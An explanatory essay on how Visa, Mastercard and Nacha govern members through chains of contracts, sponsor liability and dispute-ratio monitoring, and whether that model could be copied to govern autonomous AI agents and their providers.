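# Payment network rulebooks as a model for private governance of autonomous AI agents

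## How payment networks govern by contract, and the proposal to copy them for AI agents

Payment networks move money between accounts at different banks. Visa and Mastercard do this for card payments. In the United States, the Automated Clearing House (ACH) does it in batches for wages, bills and other transfers between bank accounts, under rules written by an association called Nacha. Each network has a rulebook that binds its member banks by contract, and the banks pass its rules down to their own customers. The rules cover who may take part, how many complaints against a business are too many, the penalties for breaches, and who bears a loss. Legislatures limit some of these rules but did not write them.

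Banks, card networks and technology companies now have to decide what rules should apply to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for a user without needing approval for each step, and an agent provider is the company that runs the agent and offers it to users. One proposal is to copy the payment networks by bringing agent providers into a chain of contracts, watching for complaints, and fining or excluding providers whose agents misbehave.

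### A card payment and a bank debit

When a shopper buys a $100 pair of shoes with a Visa card, she is the cardholder and the bank that gave her the card is the issuer. The shop, or merchant, deals with a different bank or processing firm, the acquirer, which connects the shop to Visa and is responsible to Visa for the shop. According to Visa's annual report for fiscal 2025, the shop sends the transaction data to the acquirer, which passes them to Visa, and Visa passes them to the issuer, which checks the cardholder's balance or credit line before authorizing the payment. This usually takes a few seconds, and no money has moved yet.

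When the money moves, the merchant's side gets a little less than $100. Suppose the interchange fee, which the merchant's side pays the issuer on each card payment, is $1.80, and the acquirer charges the shop $2.30 in all. (Both figures are made up; real rates vary by card, country and trade.) The issuer charges $100 to the buyer's account and pays the acquirer $98.20. The acquirer pays the shop $97.70 and keeps 50 cents, from which it must cover its own costs and Visa's fees. Visa sets the default interchange rate but does not keep the interchange. It earns fees from the banks on both sides, and it does not issue cards or lend money.

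Mastercard works the same way. According to its annual report for 2025 (Mastercard, 2026), it guarantees many of the payments that issuers owe to acquirers, which helps to explain why a network polices its members. If the issuer of a Mastercard collapsed before settling for the shoes, Mastercard could owe the $98.20. The guarantee does not cover what acquirers owe to shops, so if the acquirer collapsed, the shop would have to pursue it for the $97.70.

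With an ACH debit, the business that wants the money starts the payment. Say a gym collects $40 a month from a member who has signed a form allowing it to. The gym, called the originator, sends an instruction to its bank, the originating bank, which bundles it with many others into a file and sends the file to an ACH operator. The two operators are the Federal Reserve and The Clearing House, a company that large banks own. The operator sorts the entries and delivers this one to the member's bank, the receiving bank, which takes $40 out of the account. If the gym and its member use the same bank, the payment doesn't go through an operator. Nacha (2025) counted 6.7 billion payments in 2024 that bypassed the operators, most of them within a single bank.

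Nacha sets the rules for ACH payments but does not carry the payments itself. Its rules define what counts as a customer's authorization, how a receiving bank returns a debit, and how two banks settle a dispute about one. These rules are important because a receiving bank ordinarily doesn't learn of a debit until it arrives, whereas a card issuer can refuse a payment before the buyer leaves the shop. The receiving bank also hasn't seen the form that the gym's member signed, so it relies on the originating bank's promise that the member authorized the payment.

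### Why the rules bind people who never signed them

Visa's rules bind the shoe shop and Nacha's bind the gym because each contract in the chain requires the next one to repeat the rules. Neither business is a member of the network whose rules it must follow.

The Visa rulebook governs "the participation of our financial institution clients", and Visa's website refers merchants to their agreement with their acquirer for further requirements. The *Mastercard Rules* (2026) include a rule headed "Required Merchant Agreement Terms", so an acquirer is not entirely free to choose the terms its merchants sign. In ACH, likewise, the originating bank must get the originator to agree to follow Nacha's rules before it sends the originator's payments.

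Visa's rule on card security codes shows how the chain works. A shop must not keep a card's three-digit security code after the issuer approves the payment. Visa binds the acquirer to that rule, and the acquirer writes it into its agreement with the shop. If the shop stores the codes anyway and thieves steal them, Visa can charge the acquirer. The acquirer then recovers the money from the shop, if their agreement is well drafted and the shop can pay, or closes the shop's account. Each party that collects money does so under a signed contract with the party that pays, so enforcement doesn't require a statute about security codes.

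The chain of contracts is longer for the many small merchants that sign up with a payment facilitator, a technology firm that provides card acceptance on an acquirer's behalf. Visa estimated in its fact sheet for late 2025 that 64 million of the roughly 175 million locations that take Visa were added through payment facilitators. For more than a third of locations, then, the rules must be passed on through one more contract, and the acquirer is one step further from the business it answers for.

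Merchants accept all this because card acceptance is, for most of them, a bottleneck service, meaning one that participants cannot do without, so losing it is a real punishment. A shop that objects to a clause can refuse to sign, but then it cannot take cards.

Governing by contract also limits a network's reach, because its rules bind only those who want something from it and must sign a contract to get it. When an AI agent types its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page, the merchant and the card account are both in the chain of contracts, but the agent's provider may not have signed anything. To govern the provider, a network first has to offer it something worth signing a contract for, such as payment credentials made for agents. Visa has started to do this. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had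 nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double in the following months.

### Scale and history

According to the same report, Visa had 5.2 billion payment credentials, meaning issued card accounts, in October 2026. About 14,500 financial institutions use its network. In Mastercard's *2025 annual letter to shareholders*, chief executive Michael Miebach reports more than 3.7 billion accounts and "hundreds of millions" of places to pay. The second figure includes digital access points as well as shops, so it is not directly comparable with Visa's count of merchant locations.

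ACH handles fewer payments than Visa, but much larger ones. Nacha's *Same Day ACH and Business-to-Business Payments Propel ACH Network Volume Growth* (2026) reports 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025. That is roughly $2,600 per payment, against about $50 for the average Visa transaction. The system can reach every bank and credit union account in the United States, but the 50 largest originating banks handled 91.4% of commercial volume in 2025 (Nacha, 2026). A rule-writer in that position can affect a very large number of businesses by closely supervising a few dozen institutions, which is a good part of the appeal of copying the arrangement.

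Banks built these networks for themselves. Bank of America launched the card that became Visa in 1958 and licensed it to other banks from 1966. In 1970 the licensees took over the programme through their own membership corporation, which adopted the name Visa in 1976. A rival group of banks formed the association that became Mastercard in 1966. Bankers began work on rules for electronic transfers in the late 1960s, which led to the founding in 1974 of Nacha, which is still an association. For decades, the banks that had to obey the card rules also owned the bodies that wrote them. That ended when the card networks sold shares to the public, Mastercard in 2006 and Visa in 2008, which affected who controls the rules.

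### The proposal

In the autumn of 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, held a two-day symposium in Washington on AI agents that make payments. Participants included Mastercard, Google, Stripe, JPMorganChase, the National Consumer Law Center and several federal regulators. The association followed in January with a white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), which is the clearest statement of the proposal from within the payments industry. The paper is the association's own summary, and the association states that it does not represent a consensus among those who attended.

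The association defines an agent narrowly. Software told to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old qualifies. The customer gives it permission in advance and in general terms, and may hear about the purchase only afterward. Autopay does not qualify, because it follows a fixed trigger, and neither does a chatbot that recommends a laptop but leaves the purchase to the user.

According to the association, US law is a poor fit for payments made by AI agents. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses when someone makes an unauthorized payment from their account, but a customer who gives an agent payment credentials may have authorized whatever it then does, including its mistakes. Bank examiners do not routinely visit AI developers. The association also thinks Congress and regulators are unlikely to step in soon. It therefore suggests that the industry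 consider private network rules for all developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks involved in agent payments.

Some attendees also proposed a means of enforcement, in which a standard-setting body would certify agents and uncertified agents would be restricted or banned. Access to the major payment networks could depend on certification, with audits afterwards. Their precedents came from the card industry, which already has a common security standard for firms that handle card data and another for chip cards.

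The strongest case for the idea is that card networks can regulate across borders and update their rules quickly, whereas statutes cannot keep up with AI agents that change by the month and work internationally. The 13 April edition of Visa's rules has a summary of changes since the previous October that fills nearly twenty pages, and those changes took effect through contracts already in force around the world (Visa, 2024). Networks also make each bank liable for the businesses it brings in, which gives the bank reason to vet them carefully and spares the network from inspecting every shop. If that is not enough, the network can withdraw a service that the business needs. On this argument, applying the same system to agent providers would give the public rules, supervision and a credible punishment years before any legislature could supply them. The precedent is also better for consumers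 than a sceptic might expect, since the card networks chose to give cardholders more protection against fraud than federal law demands.

The association has a stake in this argument. Its members issue cards and collect interchange, and a common rulebook would keep agents' payments on familiar systems while placing duties on AI developers that now fall mostly on banks. It does list weaknesses: the firms that write a standard may write it for themselves, somebody has to punish violations, and rules made only for the United States could hold American developers back. Attendees also warned that the existing networks were not built for the growth they expect in agent payments. For its main support, the "decades of success" of existing systems in payments, the white paper offers little evidence, and that record needs checking part by part. The parts are these:

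- Admission, meaning who may join and who vouches for outsiders. The usual answer is a sponsor, a member that brings an outsider into the network and is liable to the network for the outsider's conduct.
- Monitoring, or how a network finds out about misconduct, which it does largely by counting disputed and returned payments.
- Sanctions, from assessments (the networks' word for a fine or cost charged to a member) up to expulsion.
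- Loss allocation, which decides who ends up out of pocket when a payment goes wrong. The best-known tool is the chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute, which takes the money back from the merchant's side.
- Rule-making: who writes the rules, who can change them, and whose interests they serve.

### Two claims that often run together

People who cite payment networks as a model for AI may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for the other.

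The narrower claim is that the networks can govern agents that pay, and to some extent they already do. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, argues in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (2026) that the most important rules for agents that shop may already exist in the card networks' operating rules and technical standards. By the firm's reading, Visa's public rulebook has had express terms on agent transactions since April 2026, while Mastercard deals with agents through product programmes and does not address them in its public transaction rules. The firm also notes that agents can avoid the card networks by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to hold them at the value of a currency such as the dollar. One protocol for doing so, Coinbase's x402, lets an agent pay a website directly, with no card network involved and no right to a chargeback. The networks can therefore govern paying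 agents only as long as those agents, or the merchants they buy from, need cards.

The wider claim is that a similar regime could enforce standards on what agents do, whether or not they spend money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a similar proposal, in which private bodies, under government authority and oversight, would certify the developers of the most advanced AI systems. Developers would opt in to gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models, whereas merchants accept card rules so that they can take card payments. A regime closer to the card networks would need a service that agent providers cannot do without and that somebody is willing to withhold.

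It would also need a source of complaints. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies when one party acts for another, will work well on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret at great speed and scale. Payment networks offer a partial answer, because they can count disputes and charge the acquirer without understanding why a merchant cheated its customers. But this method depends on a cardholder who notices an unfamiliar charge on her statement and wants her $100 back. If an agent copies a patient's medical file to the wrong place, the patient gets no statement and may never find out.

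## How sponsoring banks answer for the businesses they admit

Visa, Mastercard and Nacha leave it to each bank to vet the businesses it brings into their networks. How well this works depends on what the bank knows about a business and how much of its own money it would lose by choosing badly.

### Joining a card network

Mastercard's June 2026 rules open membership to firms that may lawfully lend, take deposits, issue electronic money or carry out payments in their home country (Rule 1.1.1). A bank that applies must already have a government supervisor. Other applicants must meet Mastercard's criteria, and Mastercard can turn anyone down. Members must also meet minimum financial requirements, which can cover their managers' experience as well as their capital (Rule 1.3).

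Mastercard can demand collateral from a member at any time. If the member doesn't provide it, Mastercard can take the money from other members' payments to that member (Rule 1.4). An ordinary creditor would usually have to go to court first.

Before an acquirer signs up the shoe shop, it must verify that the shop is a genuine business, obeys the law and can keep card data safe (Rule 5.1.1). It must also screen the shop against sanctions lists (Rule 1.2.2). The two then sign a written agreement (Rule 5.1). After that, the acquirer must monitor the shop and is responsible to Mastercard and the other members if the shop breaks the rules (Rule 5.2). To take on a new airline, cruise line or tour operator, an acquirer also needs Mastercard's written consent (Rule 5.3). These businesses collect money long before they deliver anything, so when one collapses its acquirer may have to refund months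 of sales.

Payment facilitators also need an acquirer to sponsor them. The acquirer must register the facilitator and wait for Mastercard's written confirmation before using it (Rule 7.10). The facilitator may then check, monitor and pay merchants, but the acquirer remains fully responsible if the facilitator does any of this badly (Rule 7.6.5.1).

Mastercard also bars one facilitator from operating underneath another, and it normally requires a merchant with more than $10 million a year in Mastercard and Maestro sales to sign with an acquirer directly (Rule 7.8). Schools, hospitals and some other types of merchant are exempt from signing directly. Other large merchants can stay with a facilitator if the acquirer agrees to do more oversight, which includes reviewing at least 5% of the facilitator's new merchants each month, though the acquirer may never review the rest.

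Rule 2.3 requires a member to indemnify Mastercard for losses and legal fees caused by the conduct of the member's merchants and those merchants' employees and suppliers. This applies even when the claim arises from Mastercard's own failure to enforce a rule, so an acquirer cannot argue that Mastercard should have caught the merchant first. The rule also excludes almost all of Mastercard's own liability. If a court rejects that exclusion, Mastercard owes at most $250,000 or a year's fees for the service in question, whichever is less.

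The April 2024 edition of Visa's rules covers the same topics in sections 1.2.1 (membership), 5.2.1 (merchant onboarding), 5.3.1 (acquirers' liability for payment facilitators), 10.2.2 (third-party agents) and 1.1.8 (indemnities).

### Joining ACH

A business cannot send ACH payments until it has an agreement with an originating bank or with an intermediary that has one. The bank is expected to verify the business's identity, limit how much it can send, and monitor how many of its payments are returned. Regions Bank's *Nacha warranties and obligations for third-party senders* lists these among the duties that an intermediary takes over.

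Subsection 2.4.1.1 of Nacha's rules, which Macha's *ACH Warranties and Indemnities* (2023) quotes, requires the originating bank to promise, or warrant, that both the business and the account holder have authorized the payment. If the gym forges a member's signature and collects $40, its bank has broken that warranty, even though the bank never saw the form. The bank must then compensate the receiving bank and the ACH operator for any resulting loss, including legal fees.

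In comments recorded in the Federal Register (2017), Nacha defended charging the originating side a fee when a debit turns out to be unauthorized. It reasoned that the fee puts the cost on the party best able to reduce it, by improving how payments are originated. The gym's member gets no claim of her own under Nacha's rules, which give no legal rights to account holders, originators or intermediaries, according to training slides from Macha (2024). She has to rely on her bank and on federal law.

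Many businesses use ACH through a third-party sender, such as a payroll company that pays the staff of 300 small employers. Under the test in Jefferson Bank's *obligations of originators* (2022), the payroll company is a third-party sender because the employers have contracts with it but not with the originating bank. The bank still answers for all 300 employers.

Since 2017, originating banks have had to register these senders with Nacha (subsection 2.17.3). Each entry lists the sender's name and location, and the numbers that identify it and its bank in payment files. If Nacha suspects a serious risk, it can ask the bank for more, including the names of the people in charge and the approximate number of businesses the sender serves. The bank has ten banking days to reply.

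This is a much weaker control than Mastercard's, because an originating bank has 30 days after the first payment to register a sender, whereas an acquirer must wait for approval. Nacha also allows one third-party sender to operate beneath another, provided the upper one discloses the arrangement to the bank (subsection 2.15.1). Regions Bank forbids this for its own clients. The registry can still reveal that a sender dropped by one bank continues to send payments through another.

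### The sponsor's sum

Delegation saves the networks a lot of work. Visa, for example, has only one member institution for roughly every 12,000 merchant locations. The acquirer is also better placed to check a merchant, because it handles the merchant's takings and can hold some back as a reserve against refunds. A network's own inspectors could do neither, and they would not lose money if they were careless.

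An acquirer weighs the income from a business against the losses it might have to cover. Suppose a tour operator would bring an acquirer $20,000 a year, with a 2% chance each year of a collapse that costs the acquirer $1.5 million. The expected cost is $30,000 a year, which exceeds the income, so the acquirer refuses the operator or asks for protection. If the operator leaves $600,000 in reserve, the acquirer's possible loss falls to $900,000 and the expected cost to $18,000, so the business becomes worth having. Because the acquirer makes this assessment, the network does not have to study the tour operator itself.

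Suppose the acquirer has only $500,000 to lose. That is the most it can pay if the client collapses, so its expected cost is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. It accepts the client without any reserve and expects to make $10,000 a year. The network, other members or customers bear the other $1 million of a possible loss. The threat of liability doesn't deter anyone from causing losses beyond what they can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

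With these figures, any acquirer with less than $1 million at stake will admit the merchant. A capital requirement above that level changes the decision, so Mastercard's powers over capital and collateral matter as much as its rules on checking merchants.

The problem gets worse as a weak sponsor grows. If the acquirer takes 50 such clients and their failures are independent, it earns $1 million a year and has about a 64% chance that at least one of them collapses. But it can lose its $500,000 of capital only once, so its expected cost is about $318,000, while the expected damage is $1.5 million. A thinly capitalized sponsor therefore has good reason to specialize in the clients that careful sponsors reject. Required capital has to rise with the number and riskiness of a sponsor's clients rather than stay at a fixed minimum.

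All of this assumes that the sponsor can estimate the 2%. Acquirers can, roughly, because they have decades of experience with failed travel companies.

### Where admission fails

The sum also assumes that the acquirer knows who its client is. In transaction laundering, a merchant that has passed the checks runs card payments for another business that has not. For instance, an illegal online pharmacy might charge its customers through a florist's account, and the acquirer would see a florist with growing sales. Mastercard lists detecting such schemes among the services that specialist monitoring firms provide to acquirers (Rule 7.1), and acquirers may not help merchants spread sales across several accounts to stay below monitoring thresholds (Rule 5.2). Neither measure helps much if the florist's website looks normal and the pharmacy's customers are satisfied.

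Resellers make such schemes easier. Acquirers often find merchants through these resellers, known as independent sales organizations, which typically earn commission on the accounts they bring in, while the acquirer bears any loss first. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that one reseller, Electronic Payment Systems, opened merchant accounts in the names of fictitious companies for a scam called Money Now Funding, which ran millions of dollars of victims' card payments through the accounts in 2012 and 2013. Mastercard bars service providers from subcontracting their work (Rule 7.4), but the acquirer still has to find out who is really dealing with the merchant.

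In the Wirecard case, the sponsor itself deceived people, rather than a business it had admitted. The German payments company owned a bank that was a member of both Visa and Mastercard. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trustee accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. It had attributed much of its reported profit to partner firms in Asia and Dubai, which it said processed payments where it lacked licences. The insolvency administrator concluded that this business was fictitious. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that it was real and that others stole the proceeds.

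Wirecard had the credentials a network would check before admitting a member. A government regulator supervised its bank, and a major audit firm, EY, had approved the group's accounts for years. Wirecard was still a member of both networks when it filed for insolvency, and it is unclear how much either had suspected. The partners' supposed sales would have run under other acquirers' licences, so their absence from Wirecard's own traffic would not necessarily have looked odd. Mastercard's current rules let it order an audit of any member at the member's expense, even one that bank regulators already examine (Rule 2.5). That power is useful only once somebody doubts the accounts, so a network that relies on supervisors and auditors to vouch for its members will usually be deceived if they are.

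### Who could sponsor an AI agent

Suppose a small travel agency uses an AI agent to book flights, and the agent buys 40 non-refundable tickets for the wrong week. The developer of the underlying model, the agent's provider, the travel agency, or a bank could have vouched for the agent.

| Possible sponsor | What it can see | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results, and requests that reach its own servers; little once others run copies of the model themselves | Large losses, if it is one of the biggest companies |
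| Agent provider | The user's instructions and the steps the agent took | Often little, if it is a start-up |
| Deploying firm | What it wanted, what access it gave the agent, and often the damage | Anything from a small shop's savings to a multinational's reserves |
| Bank | The amount, time and recipient of each payment, but not the instruction behind it | Substantial losses, backed by capital that its supervisor requires |

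The agent provider knows the most about what went wrong, but the bank is the most likely to have the money. Card networks handled a similar mismatch by making an acquirer responsible for each payment facilitator, and a bank could take responsibility for an agent provider in the same way. It could read the provider's records, demand a reserve or insurance, and cut the provider off. Visa has begun registering agent providers. This arrangement works only for agents that make payments, because a bank's own records would not show that an agent had sent a patient's file to the wrong clinic. For that kind of conduct, the sponsor would have to be the provider itself, a larger firm that deploys the agent, or an insurer with access to the logs.

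Model developers are harder to bring in, since they may never ask to join. Mastercard can reach such firms by designating a service provider as operationally significant and giving it 30 days to sign a contract with Mastercard directly. If the firm doesn't sign, members must stop using it within 180 days (Rule 7.11.2). A firm that signs is liable for its breaches jointly with the members that registered it (Rule 7.11.4.4). An agent network could treat a widely used model developer the same way, but only if its members could manage without that developer's models. Otherwise, the developer would control the bottleneck service.

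Shared models also weaken a sponsor's incentive to refuse risky clients. Suppose a bank has $10 million to lose and 100 agent providers apply, each with the tour operator's figures of $20,000 a year in revenue and a 2% chance of a $1.5 million loss. If the providers fail independently, the bank expects to earn $2 million and lose about $3 million, so it refuses them. If they all use the same model and a single fault would make them all fail, the bank faces a 2% chance of a $150 million loss, of which it can pay only $10 million. Its expected loss is then $200,000, so it accepts them all. Refusing would make sense only if the bank had more than $100 million to lose. The 2% would itself be a guess, because nobody has decades of loss records for AI agents.

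## How networks detect misconduct by counting disputes and returns

Visa and Mastercard wait for cardholders to complain to their banks, then compare the number of complaints with the merchant's sales. They rarely look directly at how a merchant treats its customers after it joins. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), Mastercard runs this comparison on its own network data and automatically notifies the acquirer when a merchant account crosses a threshold.

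### Visa's ratio

Visa's current system is the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which replaced five older programmes, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). It covers payments made without the card present, which are mostly online sales. Visa (2025) gives the formula:

Ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

A fraud report is an issuer's notice to Visa that a payment was fraudulent. A dispute is the issuer's demand for the money back. The formula uses the number of payments in a month, regardless of value, so a $5 sale counts as much as a $5,000 one.

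Visa classes a merchant as excessive when its ratio reaches 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The threshold was 2.2% in most regions until April 2026. An acquirer is "above standard" when its merchants' combined ratio reaches 0.5%, and excessive at 0.7%, with the same minimum of 1,500. In central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the merchant threshold is still 2.2%, but the minimum is 150 reports and disputes worth $75,000. DisputeGuard's *Chargeback Ratio Calculator*, which its publisher checked on 26 November 2026, lists the same merchant thresholds.

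Suppose an online shop in the United States makes 200,000 Visa sales in a month. Issuers report 1,900 of them as fraud and file 1,300 disputes. The combined 3,200 reports and disputes equal 1.6% of sales, which is above Visa's threshold. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists a fee of $8 for each report or dispute, so the fees for this month would total $25,600. First-time offenders get a three-month grace period, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025).

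A merchant can also face fees because its acquirer is over its own limit. Visa's fees then apply to every merchant with a ratio of 0.5% or more, at $4 per report or dispute if the acquirer is "above standard" and $8 if it is "excessive". A merchant at 0.6% may therefore pay fees every month that it would not pay if its acquirer were within the limit.

The 3,200 in the example may count some sales twice. When a cardholder tells her bank that she never made a payment, the bank reports the fraud and may also dispute the payment. As DisputeGuard notes, a sale on both lists counts twice. If all 1,300 disputes concerned payments that issuers had also reported as fraud, only 1,900 sales went wrong, or 0.95%. A shop that never ships its goods and receives 3,200 disputes for non-delivery on the same number of sales would also have a ratio of 1.6%, but it would have cheated 3,200 customers. Visa's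 formula can thus give stolen cards, where the shop is often a victim too, twice the weight of the shop's own dishonesty.

The ratio also counts fraud regardless of who bore the loss. Some merchants use 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuer confirms the buyer's identity at checkout. If a thief gets past that check, the issuer usually bears the loss and cannot file a fraud dispute. But the issuer must still report the fraud, and the report still counts against the merchant, as *The fraud report is a third ledger* (Berryman, 2026) points out. Visa's ratio measures how much fraud passes through a merchant, which is useful for protecting the network but is a poor guide to blame.

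### What Mastercard and Nacha count

Mastercard's Excessive Chargeback Program counts only chargebacks, and a separate programme covers fraud reports. Its two levels are a chargeback rate of 1.5% with at least 100 chargebacks in the month, and 3% with at least 300. The manual that lists these levels isn't public, so merchants have to learn them from their processors. If the shop in the example had the same numbers on Mastercard cards, its 1,300 chargebacks would be 0.65% of sales, well below the first level.

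Visa divides a month's complaints by the same month's sales, whereas Mastercard divides them by the previous month's sales, according to CCBill's *MasterCard Excessive Chargeback Program*. The difference matters because complaints arrive weeks after the sale. Suppose a scam doubles its sales from 100,000 in March to 200,000 in April, and 2,400 victims of the March sales file disputes in April. Visa's method gives 1.2% and misses the scam, while Mastercard's gives 2.4% and catches it. But Mastercard's method can also flag an honest shop after a busy season. If the shop makes 100,000 sales in December and 40,000 in January, 700 chargebacks in February give a ratio of 1.75%, even if all of them concern December sales.

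In ACH, a complaint takes the form of a return, in which the receiving bank sends the debit back with a code for the reason. Nacha's rules set three levels for return rates, which are measured over 60 days or two calendar months.

| Programme | What it counts | Divided by | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, merchants | Fraud reports plus disputes | Card-not-present sales in the same month | 1.5%, and at least 1,500 reports and disputes |
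| Visa, acquirers | The same, for all their merchants | The same | 0.5% and 0.7%, and at least 1,500 |
| Mastercard, merchants | Chargebacks | Sales in the previous month | 1.5% with 100 chargebacks; 3% with 300 |
| Nacha, unauthorized returns | Debits the account holder did not authorize | Debits sent | 0.5% |
| Nacha, administrative returns | Debits to closed, non-existent or wrongly numbered accounts | Debits sent | 3% |
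| Nacha, all returns | Debits returned for any reason, including lack of funds | Debits sent | 15% |

If the gym's payment company sends 10,000 debits in two months, the three levels come to 50, 300 and 1,500 returns. Only the 0.5% level is a firm limit. Nacha opens an inquiry when returns exceed either of the other two, because a high rate may have an innocent cause, such as members running short of money at the end of the month. Nobody has to complain for administrative returns to be counted, because the receiving bank's computers reject a debit to a closed account. A business with many such returns may be working from an old or stolen list.

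None of these levels helps when a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money. If a bookkeeper receives a forged email with new bank details for a supplier and pays $40,000 into the wrong account, there is no debit to return. In response, Nacha has required originating banks and the largest businesses, processors and receiving banks since March 2026 to maintain procedures reasonably intended to identify fraudulent payments, including ones that the payer authorized under false pretences. It extended these duties in June to the remaining businesses and receiving banks. The rules don't require anyone to screen every payment before it goes out, and each institution can fit its procedures to its own risks, so compliance is much harder to check than a return rate.

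### How merchants get under the line

A merchant can lower its ratio by cheating fewer people or by making more sales, and the second is often easier. The shop with 3,200 reports and disputes needs about 213,300 sales to bring its ratio down to 1.5%. That is about 13,300 extra sales, and they can be tiny. If the shop buys from itself at $1 a time and pays 30 cents in fees on each purchase, it gets the rest of its money back. The extra sales would then cost it about $4,000, compared with $25,600 in fees to Visa.

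The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Florida's attorney general accused Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, of selling a service to inflate merchants' sales counts. According to the complaint by the FTC (2023), the service, called "Value Added Promotions", ran small transactions for clients from 2013 to 2019. Subscription Insider reports that the purchases were made with prepaid debit cards. The complaint also alleged that the company sent banks misleading screenshots of its clients' websites, so that customers probably lost disputes they should have won. Vixio's *US Agency Accuses Chargeback Mitigation Firm Of Aiding Scammers* reports that the company contested tens of thousands of chargebacks for one client, Apex Capital.

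The defendants settled in November 2023. The order bars them from helping clients evade fraud monitoring and from working for certain high-risk sellers. Finextra's *FTC bars Chargebacks911 from working with high risk clients* reports that they also agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and $50,000 in legal costs, and that they said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. The payments were small for a service that the FTC says ran for six years. The company stayed in business, and by October 2025 it was selling tools for complying with Visa's new programme, according to Financial IT's *VAMP Ire* (2025).

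Another method is to spread sales over several accounts, which the industry calls load balancing. In 2019 the FTC accused a Latvian payment processor and its chief executive of doing this for a seller that had obtained accounts through dozens of shell companies, according to Manatt's *Foreign payment processor CEO settles with FTC*. If the example shop splits its sales equally among three accounts, each still has a ratio of 1.6% but only about 1,070 reports and disputes, below Visa's minimum of 1,500. Visa's acquirer ratio limits this method, because reports and disputes from all three accounts still count against the acquirer if the accounts are in the same portfolio. A merchant can avoid that limit too by opening each account with a different acquirer.

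The minimum creates a larger gap for small frauds. A fake shop with 1,400 complaints on 2,000 sales has a ratio of 70% and still isn't an excessive merchant by Visa's definition in the United States. Its acquirer may hardly notice it among 10 million other sales. Mastercard plans to deal with such cases from April 2027 through its Global Merchant Audit Program. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* describes a category for merchants with as few as five transactions, if they have a ratio of at least 50% and at least $10,000 in fraud and other chargebacks. The new categories will count reported fraud plus chargebacks filed for other reasons, so a bad sale should normally count once. Mastercard will also measure individual businesses that share a payment facilitator's account, where a bad one can currently go unnoticed.

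Visa also lets merchants lower the ratio by settling disputes early through an approved tool, because it leaves those disputes out of the count. One such tool is Visa's own Rapid Dispute Resolution, which refunds the customer automatically before a formal dispute begins. The example shop could get under 1.5% by settling just 201 of its 1,300 disputes this way. Albu (2026), in *payabl. and Visa launch dispute resolution tool for merchants*, reports that the payment firm payabl. promotes Rapid Dispute Resolution partly as a way to lower dispute ratios. Fraud reports stay in the ratio even when the merchant settles early, according to the processor Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

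This is much better than dilution because customers who complain get their money back quickly. But a subscription business can overcharge everyone, refund those who object, and keep the money of customers who didn't check their statements, while its ratio stays acceptable.

Mastercard closed part of this gap in July 2026 with a rule on suspected scams. Checkout.com explains in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* that acquirers must investigate a new merchant within 72 hours if refunds and chargebacks together exceed 5% of its purchases over 30 days, or if two issuers each report that someone manipulated a cardholder into paying. A sudden collapse in the share of payments that issuers approve can also trigger an investigation, according to Chargeflow's *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules* (2026), and since January acquirers have had to scan a new merchant's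 website before its first sale. In *Mastercard's new scam merchant initiative*, McGirr (2026) sees a shift from asking whether a merchant has done harm to asking whether it can be trusted. The change also brings back inspection, at least for new merchants, because a monthly ratio is too slow to catch a scam that may last only a few weeks.

### False complaints and missing ones

Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Digital Transactions. The number of payments it processed grew much faster, from about 138 billion in fiscal 2019 to more than 250 billion in fiscal 2025, according to its annual reports. The dispute rate therefore fell over those six years, to roughly four per 10,000 payments.

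Many of these disputes may be false. In "friendly fraud", a cardholder makes a purchase and later denies it or invents a reason for a refund. SeamlessChex, a payments vendor, says Visa estimates that friendly fraud makes up about 75% of disputes. That figure deserves little weight, because the same page gets Visa's thresholds wrong and firms that sell protection against false disputes benefit from a high number. The category is also vague, since it can include a parent who doesn't recognize a child's purchase or a customer confused by an unfamiliar company name on her statement. Nobody has a reliable count, because banks usually can't tell whether a cardholder is lying or has forgotten the purchase.

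Still, the share of false disputes matters a great deal when a network penalizes shops by ratio. If 75% of the 1,300 disputes in the example were false, removing them would cut the shop's ratio from 1.6% to about 1.1%. Visa's main answer is Compelling Evidence 3.0, a procedure that Visa (2026) says is meant to identify cardholders who took part in purchases they now call fraudulent. Visa excludes qualifying fraud reports from the ratio. This helps shops with good records and regular customers more than new shops.

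Missing complaints distort the ratio in the other direction. Mastercard's (2025) guide for banks and merchants cites a survey in which 74% of scammed adults had reported the scam to the payment service, so about a quarter had not. The survey could count only people who knew they had been scammed. Networks can detect a few kinds of abuse without any complaint. Visa, for instance, looks for enumeration, in which criminals use machines to guess card numbers. It acts when a merchant has at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up 20% of its authorization requests. Visa can see these attacks in its own data, but a dishonest sale looks like an honest one until the buyer objects.

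Counting disputes and returns detects misconduct only when a victim notices and complains, so it could miss much of what goes wrong when AI agents shop. If an agent buys a laptop for $30 more than an identical one costs elsewhere, its user gets a working laptop and a charge she expected, so she has no reason to dispute it.

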